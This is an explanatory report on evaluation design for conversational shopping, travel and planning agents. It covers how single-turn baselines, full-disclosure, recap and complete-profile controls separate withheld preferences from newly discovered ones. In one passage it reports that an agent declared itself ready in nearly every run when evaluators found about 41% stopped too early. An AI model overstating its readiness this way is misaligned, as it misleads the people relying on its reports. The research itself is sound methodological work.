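# Fair one-shot controls for conversational agents: giving the single-turn baseline full information, and what the comparison can show

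## What is a one-shot control for a conversational agent?

A conversational agent is an AI system that exchanges several messages with a user before or while doing a task, such as booking a flight, handling a return or helping someone write. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) lists three shopping agents: OpenAI's ChatGPT Shopping Research, Perplexity Shopping and Amazon's Rufus. Each chats with shoppers to find out what they want, searches for products and recommends some. A one-shot control is a comparison condition that keeps the same system and task but allows the user only one message, so the system has to do the task without any further messages from the user. If the conversation produces a better result, how well a researcher can explain the difference depends heavily on what that one message contained.

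Conversation is useful because most first requests are underspecified, meaning they leave out details that affect whether the result will suit the user. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test environment for travel-planning agents, gives several reasons for this: people often ask before they have finished working out their goal, their intent takes shape during the exchange, and they sometimes soften or hide what they want for social or strategic reasons.

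Real chat logs fit this picture. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, searched 8,133 conversations for explicit cues such as a budget, a place, a deadline or a request for evidence. Among conversations with at least five user messages and at least one such cue, the first message contained every kind of cue the user would ever give in only 15.7% of a commercial collection and 12.2% of a public one. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the keyword rules miss cues that users put less plainly and because one would expect requests to be spread out in long conversations. More importantly, as Tannenbaum acknowledges, nobody can tell from the transcript alone whether a user who mentions a budget in the fourth message knew it all along, learned it from the system's replies, or changed their mind. An experiment is needed to tell these cases apart.

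### Testing an agent with people and with simulated users

The obvious way to test a conversational agent is to recruit people and have them use it for a task. *SimulatorArena* (2025) describes such human studies as the gold standard. But they are slow and expensive, so many researchers instead use a user simulator, which is a language model or program that plays the user, following a hidden profile and rules about what to reveal.

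*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes τ-Bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. A simulated customer receives instructions, for example to return an order that has already arrived. The agent has to get the necessary details from the customer, follow the shop's policy and make the right changes in a database. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's replies contain all the information the instructions require.

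Simulated users are imperfect substitutes for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 τ-Bench tasks, using the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators, which tended to give more detail per message and tolerate the agent's mistakes. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed and changed the model that played the customer, success on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A score therefore depends on both the agent and the user, including how much the user says and when.

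### What a control condition does

A control condition is a version of an experiment that leaves out the factor under study and keeps everything else the same. Subtracting its result from the main result gives the effect of whatever differed between the two versions, which is ideally only that factor.

*Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, a review of comparison groups in trials of therapy delivered by software, notes that less stringent controls lead to larger measured effects. Patients on a waiting list know they are not being treated, so a comparison with them combines the effect of the therapy with the effect of expecting to get better. *Active Ingredients in Digital Cognitive Interventions* describes a cleaner design, in which researchers test whether rewards are what makes a training program work by comparing the full program with a copy that is identical except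 for the rewards. *Describing what the body plays*, a reporting checklist for studies of body percussion, states the general rule that the comparison condition determines what a study may conclude.

A one-shot baseline that gets only the user's short opening request is much like a waiting-list control. It lacks both the conversation and every fact that the user mentioned later.

### The shopper and the running shoes

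This example, used throughout, is slightly adapted from *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark of shopping and travel agents. A shopper asks an agent for white running shoes under $80. The shopper knows their size but doesn't think to mention it until the agent asks. The agent then shows a shoe with a carbon-fibre plate in the sole, a feature the shopper had never heard of and now wants.

That makes four preferences: colour, price, size and plate. Together they form the scoring key, the set of preferences against which an evaluator judges the final result. *ACCORD* gives each preference a mark between 0 and 1 and takes the average, provided that the agent bought the right kind of product at all. Suppose that an agent with nothing but the opening request buys a white pair for $70, in the wrong size and with no plate. It satisfies two preferences out of four and scores 0.5. After a conversation the same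 agent buys a pair that satisfies all four and scores 1. (With equal weights a wrong size costs no more than a wrong colour, which anyone who has worn the wrong size will find odd. A scoring key is somebody's decision, too.)

The conversation led to a better purchase, raising the score by half a point. Half of that gain came from a number the shopper could have typed at the start, and the other half came from a wish the shopper didn't have yet. The two scores would be the same if the gain were split differently between these sources.

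In *ACCORD*'s shopping tasks, preferences that form only when the agent shows the user something make up 7.2% of the scoring key, while firm preferences that the user holds but has not mentioned make up 57.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models in the study, scored about 0.80 on the unmentioned preferences and 0.23 on those the agent has to bring out. An agent could therefore raise its average score on these tasks considerably without ever helping a shopper form a new preference.

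### What could have caused the better purchase

When a conversation leads to a better purchase than a single request does, there are at least four possible causes, and they can all operate at once.

1. Information passed on late. The shopper knew the size from the beginning, and the agent learned it in the third message.
2. A newly formed preference. The shopper saw the carbon-fibre plate and decided to have one.
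3. Extra attempts or extra computation. The agent proposed a pair, the shopper turned it down, and the agent tried again. Or it simply ran more searches and wrote more text before buying.
4. The form of the input. The same facts reached the agent in a different order, in different words or in smaller pieces, and the model handled them better or worse for that reason.

The last two are easy to overlook because they have nothing to do with what the shopper wants. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, show how large they can be. They cut complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or database queries into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. The 15 models averaged about 90% when they got the whole instruction in one message and 65% when the same information was spread over several. The simulated user held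 the full instruction from the start, so it had nothing to discover during the conversation. The 25-point gap appeared even though the scoring favored the conversations, which counted as successes if any of the model's answers was correct, while the single message gave the model only one try.

The models in that study date from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may cope better. The finding still matters for a control because the conversational format can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. An agent might help a shopper work out what they want, then mix up the details it has collected over ten messages. The difference between the conversational and one-shot scores combines both effects, so a small difference may hide a large benefit and a large loss.

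In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) built an agent that helps people choose start times for ten schools in San Francisco. Language models played the principals, parents and officials, each with an internal utility function, a formula that gives every possible timetable a value. Conversations reached the timetable with the highest value 65% of the time, and single exchanges 17% of the time. Any of the four causes could explain this gap. A simulated principal may have mentioned more over a conversation, or realized what mattered only after seeing a timetable. The agent may also have benefited from making several proposals, or from getting the requirements a few at a time.

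### Withholding and discovery

Two of the candidate causes concern the user. The first is withholding, which means leaving unsaid a preference that the user already holds. The term does not imply blame. A shopper may withhold their size to save typing, or their true budget limit in the hope of a cheaper offer. A simulated user may withhold preferences because its instructions require it, as with the traveller in *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), who reveals nothing from the profile unless the assistant asks.

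Discovery means that the user comes to hold or recognise, during the conversation, a preference they could not have stated at the start, even if asked. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a personal essay in "a unique tone". The assistant asks what kind of tone, and the user has no answer. One draft is too emotional and the next is too distant. The user realises only after several rounds that they want something restrained that still reveals a good deal about them.

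The literature doesn't use the word "discovery" consistently. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), the model discovers facts about the user that the user already knew. In this report, that counts as the end of withholding rather than as discovery.

A rough way to separate the two is to ask whether the user could have answered if asked at the very start. The shopper could have answered about size but not about the plate. Saracay and colleagues tried something close to this test with 25 people, who imagined shopping for a sweater and were asked about ten features, such as neckline and material. They could answer straight away, or ask for examples or an explanation first. Everyone asked for help on at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study was small, the purchase was imaginary, and any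 written preference counted, however lightly held. Still, it is direct evidence that ordinary shoppers have gaps that a question alone doesn't fill, and that these gaps differ from person to person, since gender was the only feature that fell into the same class for all 25.

### Why the cause matters

Designers need to know what causes the gap because the cause determines how the agent should use the user's time. If late information explains the gap, the agent should ask good questions, though a request form with a box for shoe size might collect the same fact without an agent. If discovery explains it, a form won't help, because the shopper would leave the box for carbon-fibre plates empty or fill it in at random. The agent then has to show products and explain them. If extra attempts explain it, it may be enough to let the system work longer on a single request, without asking the shopper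 for anything more.

Saracay and colleagues sort product features by what a person needs before forming a view: a plain question is enough for price, seeing real options helps with features people judge by eye, and technical features call for an explanation. They tested five models on simulated shoppers built this way. All five asked questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions per conversation, and a fifth of its questions only checked things the shopper had already made clear. An evaluation would give developers no reason to change these behaviors if it couldn't distinguish preferences the shopper already had but revealed late from preferences the shopper formed during the conversation.

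The right mixture probably also shifts within a single conversation. In a user study, *When and How to Ask* (2026) compared asking about attributes with showing items. Participants mostly chose the questions in the early stages, and neither approach suited every stage.

### The conditions to compare

Five conditions, each with a letter for its score, are enough to begin separating the causes. In the conversation condition (C), the agent and the user exchange messages before the evaluator scores the result. The other four are one-shot. The opening-only baseline (O) gives the agent only the user's short first request. In the full-disclosure control (D), the user states everything they know about their preferences at the start. The recap control (R) gives a fresh copy of the model one message containing everything the user had said by the end of the conversation. The complete-profile control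 (P) supplies every preference in the scoring key, including those the user had not yet formed. Researchers call both D and P "full information", although only P includes the shopper's preference about the carbon-fibre plate.

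## How can withheld information be mistaken for discovery?

Suppose a researcher removes one instruction from a fully specified task, gives it to a simulated user, and tells that user not to mention it until the agent asks. Two agents then attempt the task, one that can ask questions and one that can't. The first will almost always do better, because the researcher has made conversation the only way to get the missing instruction. The size of its advantage depends largely on how much the researcher removed. The conversation hasn't helped the user discover a preference, but the scores look just as they would if it had.

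*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this experiment that kept the complete instructions as a third condition. Its agents build predictive models from tables of data. One original task, on bike sharing, asks the agent to predict the column "count". The researchers renamed that column "val_1", added a decoy called "val_2" with the same spread of values, and changed the request to "predict value". Without a chance to ask which column was meant, agents had to guess, and the five tested built their model for the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the 51 tasks of this kind. When the researchers allowed one question before the modelling began, the range fell to between 2% and 24%.

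GPT-5.4's average score rose from 0.32 to 0.52 with the question, but it scored 0.61 with the original, complete instructions. The first two scores alone would look like a strong argument for talking to users. A second set of 61 tasks hid the scoring method instead of the column. Across both sets and all five agents, asking a question never gave a higher average than having the full instructions from the start. In the notation of the last section, C beats O but not D. One would expect this pattern when a conversation only returns what the researchers took out, and it is visible only with the third condition.

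Stoisser and colleagues use a language model, which they call a clarification oracle, to answer the agent's questions. It answers truthfully, has information only about the missing item and refuses every other request. They describe it as a causal probe that tests whether an agent can get the missing fact from a perfect source and whether having that fact repairs the score. They say it does not simulate a stakeholder. Allowing only one question understates what a longer exchange could recover, but the oracle is always available and truthful, so it also overstates what real colleagues would provide. The oracle can't measure discovery either, because it was given the right column from the start.

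### How benchmarks keep the user quiet

A revelation rule specifies when a user simulator may state a given preference. Several well-known benchmarks depend on such rules, whose details affect what a score means.

In *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, the simulated traveller reveals nothing from their profile unless asked. The paper calls the preferences in that profile "implicit", meaning that the traveller knows them but the assistant can't see them. If the assistant asks about something outside the profile, the traveller is instructed to reply that they have no particular preference. The traveller therefore can't form a new preference during the conversation, however good the assistant's suggestions are, so anything the assistant learns about their preferences was withheld information.

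The same benchmark has 500 single-turn and 500 multi-turn tasks. GPT-5.1, for instance, scored 73.8 on the single-turn tasks and 71.3 on the multi-turn tasks. The difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure the effect of conversation, because the two sets contain different requests. The researchers sorted the requests by whether two models asked follow-up questions in trial runs, and the single-turn tasks don't use a traveller profile.

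Qian and colleagues make their simulated traveller more demanding. When asked a specific question that matches a preference, the traveller hints at one preference instead of stating it directly. The traveller accepts "What exact model of the car do you like?" but treats "Do you have any preferences for the car?" as too vague and asks for something more concrete. After three turns in a row without a successful question, the traveller volunteers one preference at random.

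The traveller refuses to answer if an agent asks for a list of everything that matters about the hotel, even though most people would consider this a good question. In the main test, models learned between 14% and 34% of the preferences, and more than half of what one small model, Qwen3-8B, learned came from hints the traveller gave unprompted. These figures partly measure how well a model copes with the traveller's rules.

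*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to scoring. Its benchmark, OR-Clarify, starts with complete descriptions of planning problems such as vehicle routing. The researchers hide about half of the facts that could change the mathematical model, such as whether a courier must return to the starting point, which yields 100 cases with 178 hidden facts in total. The simulated user never volunteers these facts, and the agent gets exact credit for one only by asking about it or explicitly checking an assumption about it. A fact offered unasked would earn no exact credit, and neither would a vague catch-all question.

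A full-disclosure control would score close to zero on this measure, even if the agent went on to write a flawless model, because it would already know everything and have nothing left to ask. Testing whether conversation leads to better plans requires scoring the plans themselves.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* uses a setup modeled on Twenty Questions, with what it calls a passive user, who has fixed preferences and only answers questions. In one example, the user wants restaurant recommendations for a visit to Mumbai and avoids spicy food entirely. The user reveals this in answer to GPT-4o-mini's third question. With Qwen2.5-7B, it takes until the fifth, after the user has talked happily about Maharashtrian cuisine. A real person with this restriction would have known about it before the conversation began and would probably have mentioned it sooner.

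The same paper tests how much the rule matters. In a variant of its text-summary task, the assistant shows a draft summary each turn, and the user may comment on the draft instead of answering the question. Across three kinds of text and two models, success rates rise from 64–80% to 80–100%. The models could evidently write the summaries once they knew what the user wanted. The variant gives the user both a draft to react to and permission to comment without being asked, so it isn't a clean test of disclosure. But the simulated user's preferences are the same in both versions, so new preferences can't explain the improvement.

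Newer benchmarks also withhold information from the agent. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) withholds each traveller's preferences so that the agent can learn them only through dialogue. Its simulated travellers pass on their turn except in five listed situations, such as when the agent addresses them by name. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), the simulated user accepts or rejects complete plans based on six preferences it never reveals, so the agent has to infer them from those decisions.

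The school-timetable study by Drossman and colleagues uses a fairer baseline. Its 17% success rate for single exchanges comes from simulated decision-makers who tried to share all the relevant information at once, which is a much better comparison than a vague request. However, it is unclear how much of that information they managed to share.

### What ACCORD separates, and what it leaves out

*ACCORD* comes closest to separating withheld preferences from new ones. Its 100 shopping scenarios average 4.9 preferences each, and its 100 travel scenarios average 11.3. Each preference is one of four kinds. A "hard underspecified" preference is firm but unmentioned, like the shoe size in the running example. A "soft" preference is flexible, so the agent gets partial credit for missing it. An "unachievable" preference is one that nothing on offer satisfies, such as strawberry protein powder that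 is out of stock, and the user has a fallback, such as vanilla. A "triggered" preference forms only when the agent brings up the relevant feature.

The benchmark tested Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with two prompts. ReAct has the agent write a short rationale before each action. UncReAct also makes the agent state whether it is unsure what the user wants and, if so, speak to the user before doing anything else. The table gives the range of scores over these ten combinations, counting only runs in which the agent finished the task.

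| Kind of preference | What the simulated user's rule says | Share of scoring key (shopping / travel) | Score, shopping | Score, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecified | State it only when the agent asks directly, and never several at once | 57.3% / 44.4% | 0.71–0.84 | 0.36–0.88 |
| Soft underspecified | Admit flexibility only after the agent reports difficulty | 15.3% / 19.8% | 0.87–0.93 | 0.49–0.95 |
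| Unachievable | Give the fallback only after the agent reports that the first choice is unavailable | 20.2% / 20.3% | 0.61–0.82 | 0.21–0.61 |
| Triggered | State it only when the agent brings up the specific feature | 7.2% / 15.6% | 0.09–0.30 | 0.20–0.66 |

Llama with the second prompt has the lowest travel figure in every row, and it finished fewer than a quarter of its travel tasks. Without that combination, the hard preferences range from 0.66 to 0.88 and the triggered ones from 0.38 to 0.66.

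Only triggered preferences resemble discovery. General questions do not reveal them, because the user deflects such questions. The user could have stated the hard and soft preferences in the first message, along with the first choice that turns out to be unavailable. Fallbacks are less clear, because some people know from the start that they would settle for vanilla, while others decide when they hear that strawberry has sold out. In the simulation, however, the fallback exists from the beginning.

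Even here the resemblance is imperfect. The simulator's instructions contain the triggered preference from the start, with a note to reveal it only if the agent mentions it, so the "forming" is something the researchers stipulate. Some of the examples are also doubtful. A sample travel scenario marks as triggered the traveller's refusal to fly with United, Alaska or American Airlines. Someone who has ruled out three airlines presumably did so before this conversation, and could have said so in the first message.

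The low scores for triggered preferences may be partly due to the simulator. In checks of its behaviour, GPT-5.1 playing the user revealed a triggered preference in only 78% of the shopping cases and 75% of the travel cases where it should have. *ACCORD* calls triggered preferences the hardest kind in both domains. Its results support this for shopping, but in travel, six of the ten combinations did worse on unachievable preferences than on triggered ones.

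One likely reason is that an agent can satisfy a triggered preference by accident. The travel tasks offer about 14 options per category, such as flights or hotels, and only one satisfies every preference. An agent that finds this option by asking about price and departure time also satisfies the triggered preference, even though the traveller never formed it.

Similarly, a good score on known but withheld preferences doesn't prove that the agent drew them out. With the first prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.71 on the shopper's unmentioned firm preferences. Its median number of messages to the shopper was zero, so it asked nothing in at least half of the completed runs. Perhaps many products happen to have the features these shoppers want, or perhaps the language model that graded the purchases was lenient, since its instructions tell it to accept close matches.

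*ACCORD* reports neither an opening-only baseline, which would have shown how well an agent does by guessing, nor a full-disclosure control, which would have shown how well it shops when it doesn't need to ask. Its two conditions are two ways of prompting an agent that can converse, so its results don't show how much conversation adds to a single message. The full-disclosure control would be easy to build because the researchers have already labelled every preference, and the opening message could list all of them except the triggered ones.

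### Why users leave preferences out

What a full-disclosure control can show depends on whether the user withheld a preference on instruction, to save effort or for advantage.

The effect of withholding is easy to test when an instruction causes it. If a simulated shopper doesn't mention their size because of a line in the prompt, the researcher can delete that line and change nothing else about the shopper. If the conversational agent's lead over the one-shot condition then disappears, the lead came from that instruction.

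Real people often leave details out because typing is tedious or because they don't think of them until someone asks. Benchmark designers cite this to defend their rules. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* argues that users seldom recall or state every relevant preference upfront, which is plausible, though the paper offers no data on how often this happens. A full-disclosure control requires more work from such users than they would normally do. If it matches the conversation, the conversation probably led to no discovery, but it may still have been worth having, because answering a question like "what size?" takes less effort than writing a complete brief.

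Strategic concealment is harder to handle, because the user's silence affects the outcome in its own right. Suppose the agent belongs to the shop and can set the price. The shopper would pay up to $80 but, unlike before, doesn't say so. The shoes cost the shop $30, and all it knows is that shoppers' limits range evenly from $40 to $100. At a price p within that range it earns p − 30 from each buyer, and a fraction (100 − p)/60 of shoppers will buy. Its expected profit per shopper is therefore

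(p − 30)(100 − p)/60,

which is highest at p = $65. The shopper buys at that price and is $15 better off than if they had paid their limit.

In the full-disclosure control, the shopper announces the $80 limit, the shop charges $80, and the shopper loses the $15 saving. If the scoring key rewards a low price, the control does worse than a conversation in which the shopper kept quiet, even though the agent knew more. The gap in favour of conversation measures what the shopper gained by not answering, but a researcher may credit it to discovery. The error can also run the other way. A shopper with a limit of $60 would leave empty-handed at a price of $65, but gets the shoes for $60 after disclosing the limit.

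Economists have studied this problem for decades. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what later became known as cheap talk, in which an informed person sends a message that costs nothing and that the listener can't check. They showed that when the two parties' interests differ, the speaker can't credibly convey exactly what they know. At best, the message places the truth within a range. In their standard example the truth is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, the listener wants to choose an action equal to it, and the speaker wants the action to be higher by an amount b. Both lose more the further the action is from their ideal, in proportion to the square of the distance. The speaker can then distinguish N ranges only if

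2N(N − 1)b < 1.

When b = 0.05, the message can distinguish up to three ranges, and when b is 0.25 or more, it conveys no information. Haggling over price is an extreme case. All shoppers want the shop to believe their limit is low, whatever it really is, so they would all send whichever message gets the lowest price.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a seller who may stay silent about a product's quality but can't lie about it, because buyers can verify what the seller says. Buyers who understand this assume the worst when the seller says nothing. The seller with the best product therefore discloses, then the one with the second-best has reason to, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain from speaking. Similarly, a shopper who can prove that a rival shop charges $60 benefits from showing the proof, so a shopper who shows nothing probably has no such offer.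 Silence is informative in these cases, but not when a simulator stays silent because of a line in its prompt.

Forced disclosure is therefore not a neutral control when interests conflict, because it changes the user's bargaining position as well as the agent's information. It also assumes honesty, which researchers can impose on a simulator but not on a person. A shopper told to reveal everything may falsely give $60 as their limit. Researchers can instead give the full information to an agent that works only for the shopper and doesn't tell the shop the limit, or they can fix prices in advance so that the shopper has less reason to hide anything.

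The travel benchmark of Qian and colleagues does the latter. Their simulated travellers choose among options that the researchers generated beforehand, so hiding information can't get them a better fare. *GroupTravelBench* is closer to a real conflict because its agent has to find a compromise among several travellers. A real traveller in such a group might describe a mild wish as a firm one to get their way. In the benchmark, a setting determines whether the simulated travellers tend to agree to a compromise or politely refuse one on anything they feel strongly about.

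### The case for withholding rules

The rules are still useful. An agent that handles vague requests needs to notice what is missing and ask for it, and a test can measure that skill only if asking affects the result. When the user in the summary task could comment freely on drafts, five of the six combinations of model and text type reached at least 96%, leaving little room to distinguish good questioners from poor ones. A fixed rule also withholds the same facts from every agent, which human volunteers would not do.

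The skill is also difficult. Ge and colleagues tested four models without special scaffolding, and the best, Opus 4.8, recovered all the important hidden facts in 58% of runs. Their own method, which keeps a running list of open issues, raised another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 51% to 68% when questions came with suggested answers, but it used about ten questions per case instead of two or three. When the same method used free-form questions, the agent reported that it was ready to model in nearly every run, but the evaluators judged that about 41% of the runs had stopped too early. A test that gave the agent everything at the start would not detect these failures.

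A good test of whether agents ask questions when they need to should include some complete requests, or an agent that always asks will get top marks. When Stoisser and colleagues encouraged their agents to ask, the agents asked needless questions on fully specified tasks. In the column-prediction set, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's needless questions were about style. With a more cautious prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked questions on 94% of the ambiguous tasks in that set and on none of the complete ones. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing scoring method.

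Such tests should be named after the skill they measure. Ge and colleagues accurately call theirs clarification. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* uses the term "latent information discovery", which is misleading. A product team that reads this term may decide that its agent should show shoppers unfamiliar features, even though the test only rewarded asking for details shoppers already knew, such as their shoe size.

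## Does "full information" mean all the user knows or all that is scored?

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for the facts they need when they plan delivery routes, work shifts and similar operations. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows several facts that the agent's records lack, such as "vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00". In one condition, the agent has to ask for these facts. In the "all-info" condition, it has them all from the start. The name fits because the operator knows all the missing facts before the conversation begins.

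For the shopper with the running shoes, "all the information" could mean the colour, price and size that the shopper knew at the start, or it could also include the carbon-fibre plate. If the agent buys a shoe without a plate unless someone mentions plates, it scores 0.75 with the first set of information and 1 with the second. A conversation that ends with the perfect pair therefore beats the first control but only ties with the second. A researcher who used the second might conclude that a good brief would have worked as well as the conversation, although the shopper could not have written that brief without knowing about the plate.

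In many benchmarks the ambiguity makes no difference. *ACCORD* compares itself with six earlier tests of interactive agents, including τ-Bench and UserBench, and finds that none of them has preferences that form during the conversation. When a simulated user knows from the start every preference that will be scored, a message with everything the user knows contains the same preferences as one with everything the evaluator will score. This is also true of the planning problems that Ge and colleagues built, where the simulated user has access to all the hidden facts.

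The two messages differ greatly for the simulated shoppers of Saracay and colleagues. Each shopper has a "preference state", the set of features on which they have formed a preference so far. In the fashion tasks it starts with an average of 3.9 of the 36.7 features that apply to the item the shopper will eventually want, and in the film tasks with 1.7 of 87.6.

Even "what the user knows at the start" needs defining. A shopper who could have answered a question about colour at the start already knew their favourite colour, whether or not it was in the initial preference state. The fashion shoppers have about 6.1 features they would reveal if simply asked, and the film shoppers have about 8.6. A full-disclosure message for fashion should therefore contain about six features, not just the four in the initial preference state. If the simulator states only its initial preferences, the control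 is too weak, and the researcher would credit the conversation with discovering a favourite colour that the shopper already knew.

### Five scores and the differences between them

The table applies the five conditions to the shoe shopper, assuming that the agent correctly handles everything it is told and, as before, gets the size wrong unless it is told the size.

| Score | What the agent has to work with | Preferences it has | Result |
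|---|---|---|---|
| O, opening-only baseline | The user's short first request | Colour, price | 0.5 |
| D, full-disclosure control | One message with everything the user knows at the start | Colour, price, size | 0.75 |
| R, recap control | One message with everything the user had said by the end of the conversation | Colour, price, size, plate | 1 |
| C, conversation condition | The conversation itself | Colour, price, size, plate | 1 |
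| P, complete-profile control | One message with every preference in the scoring key | Colour, price, size, plate | 1 |

The scheme combines designs that researchers have used separately, and none of the studies discussed so far includes all five conditions. Opening-only baselines are common, as are complete-profile controls, which are often called "oracle" or "fully specified". The closest design to the recap control is a setting in which Laban and colleagues join the pieces of an instruction into one message. Full disclosure by the user is rarer, although the single exchanges in the school-timetable study came close to it.

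The advantage of conversation over the opening request splits into three parts:

C − O = (D − O) + (R − D) + (C − R).

This is true by arithmetic, because D and R cancel. It is useful because each part has a different explanation.

D − O measures volunteering, which is the improvement the user could have produced by saying more at the start, without help from the agent. For the shopper, this is 0.25, all of it due to the size.

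R − D measures what the conversation added to the content. Both scores come from a single message to the same model, so the difference reflects what the messages contain. For the shopper, the difference is another 0.25, due to the plate.

C − R measures the effect of conversational form. The agent has the same facts from the user in both conditions, but in one it collected them over several messages. The difference is negative if the model loses or mixes up details. It can be positive if, for instance, the agent searched the shop between messages and found information about the stock.

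Another difference, P − R, measures preferences that never came up in the conversation, so it is not part of the sum. If the agent had never shown the shopper a shoe with a plate, P − R would be 0.25.

Two of these labels hold only if the conversation brings out everything the user already knew. Suppose the shopper sees the plate and asks for it, but nobody mentions size. The recap then contains colour, price and plate. R equals D even though the shopper discovered a preference, because R − D is the value of what the conversation added minus the value of what it failed to collect. P − R is 0.25 because the recap omits size, which the shopper knew all along. Researchers can detect this by listing which preferences are in the recap but not in the full-disclosure message, and vice versa.

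### A worked example with 64 items

Suppose a shop stocks 64 pairs of shoes, one for each combination of six yes/no features. Each preference the agent learns halves the number of pairs that might be right. The agent picks at random among the remaining pairs and succeeds only if it picks the one that satisfies all six preferences. After it learns k preferences, its chance of success is 2^k/64.

The shopper's opening request contains two preferences, which leaves 16 pairs and gives O = 6.25%. The shopper knows four preferences, so full disclosure leaves four pairs and D = 25%. The conversation brings out those four and one new preference, which leaves two pairs and gives R = 50%. During the conversation, however, the agent sometimes loses track of what the shopper told it, and these handling losses reduce C to 40%. With all six preferences only one pair is left, so P = 100%. In percentage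 points,

33.75 = 18.75 + 25 − 10.

Volunteering would have produced 18.75 points, the new preference added 25, and the conversational form subtracted 10. The sixth preference never came up, which explains the 50-point difference between R and P.

The second and third rows of the table below each change one thing. In the second, the agent handles the conversation worse. In the third, it handles everything perfectly but brings out only the four preferences the shopper already knew.

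| Conversation | O | D | R | C | P | C − O | C − D | P − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new preference, small losses | 6.25 | 25 | 50 | 40 | 100 | 33.75 | 15 | 60 |
| One new preference, large losses | 6.25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 | 18.75 | 0 | 75 |
| No new preference, no losses | 6.25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 18.75 | 0 | 75 |

The last two conversations have the same scores for O, D, C and P, but the shopper discovered something in only one of them. Only the recap control distinguishes them. The opening-only baseline can also be misleading. In the third row, conversation raises the success rate from 6.25% to 25% even though the shopper discovers nothing.

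The size of each part depends on the scoring rule. *ACCORD* reports both the average share of preferences satisfied and the share of tasks in which the agent satisfied every preference. The example so far uses the second, stricter measure. Under the average, an agent that picks at random satisfies half of the preferences it doesn't know about, so O is 66.7%, D is 83.3% and R is 91.7%. Volunteering now adds 16.7 points and the new preference adds 8.3. Disclosure therefore accounts for most of the gain under the average, whereas discovery did under the stricter measure. A statement such as "half the gain came from discovery" means little without the scoring rule.

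### What a piece of information is worth

The standard way to value information in decision theory is to compare the best result a person can expect with it and without it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966), and notes that Rao and Daumé (2018) used a version of it to rank clarification questions.

The expected value of perfect information is the most that any information could be worth. Let θ stand for the true preferences, a for the agent's action and U(θ, a) for the resulting score. Then

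EVPI = E[max over a of U(θ, a)] − max over a of E[U(θ, a)].

E is the average over the possible preferences. In the first term the agent learns the preferences and then picks the best action for them, while in the second it has to pick one action for all the possibilities. After the shopper's opening request, the first term is 100% and the second is 6.25%, so perfect information is worth 93.75 percentage points. Its value can never be negative, because an agent could ignore the information.

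A single question is usually worth less, because its answer leaves some uncertainty. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use this calculation to decide whether an agent should ask or act. If V(b) is the best expected score given the agent's current beliefs b, the value of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b after answer y) − V(b),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y and p(y) is the probability of each. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds c, the cost of bothering the user, and otherwise acts. In the shop with 64 pairs, a question about one of the known but unstated preferences raises the chance of success from 6.25% to 12.5%, so it is worth 6.25 points. A question about a preference the shopper hasn't formed is worth nothing, since the shopper can't answer it.

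The next question about a known preference is worth 12.5 points, twice as much as the one before. If each question carries a 7-point penalty, an agent that looks only one question ahead, like that of Dong and colleagues, will not ask the first one. Yet two questions would gain 18.75 points for a total penalty of 14. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) point out that a question can be valuable because its answer makes later questions useful.

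Dong and colleagues compared their method with several alternatives, including an agent that acts on the first request without asking anything. For their shopping task, they shortened requests such as "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" to "buy a t-shirt". Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings, which is good evidence that it chooses well when to ask. But the agent that asks nothing is an opening-only baseline. It does worse in the shopping task because it lacks the details that the researchers removed.

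Information has value only if it changes what the agent does. In one task from Tang and colleagues, the agent plans a candy factory's blend of ingredients. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so asking about it has no value. The price of maltose does change the blend. The researchers measure a fact's value by the worst case rather than the average, as the loss that the safest plan can still suffer if the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. They pair facts that change the best plan with similar-sounding ones that don't. Before submitting a first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions uncovered only slightly more of the first kind (39% to 52%) than of the second (32% to 41%).

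The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about door-to-door rides, knowing about vehicle 1's early return is worth 0.353 (on a scale from 0 to 1) to an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 to one that has all the other hidden facts. Knowing about a 25-minute limit on rides is worth nothing by itself, but 0.141 when combined with the other hidden facts.

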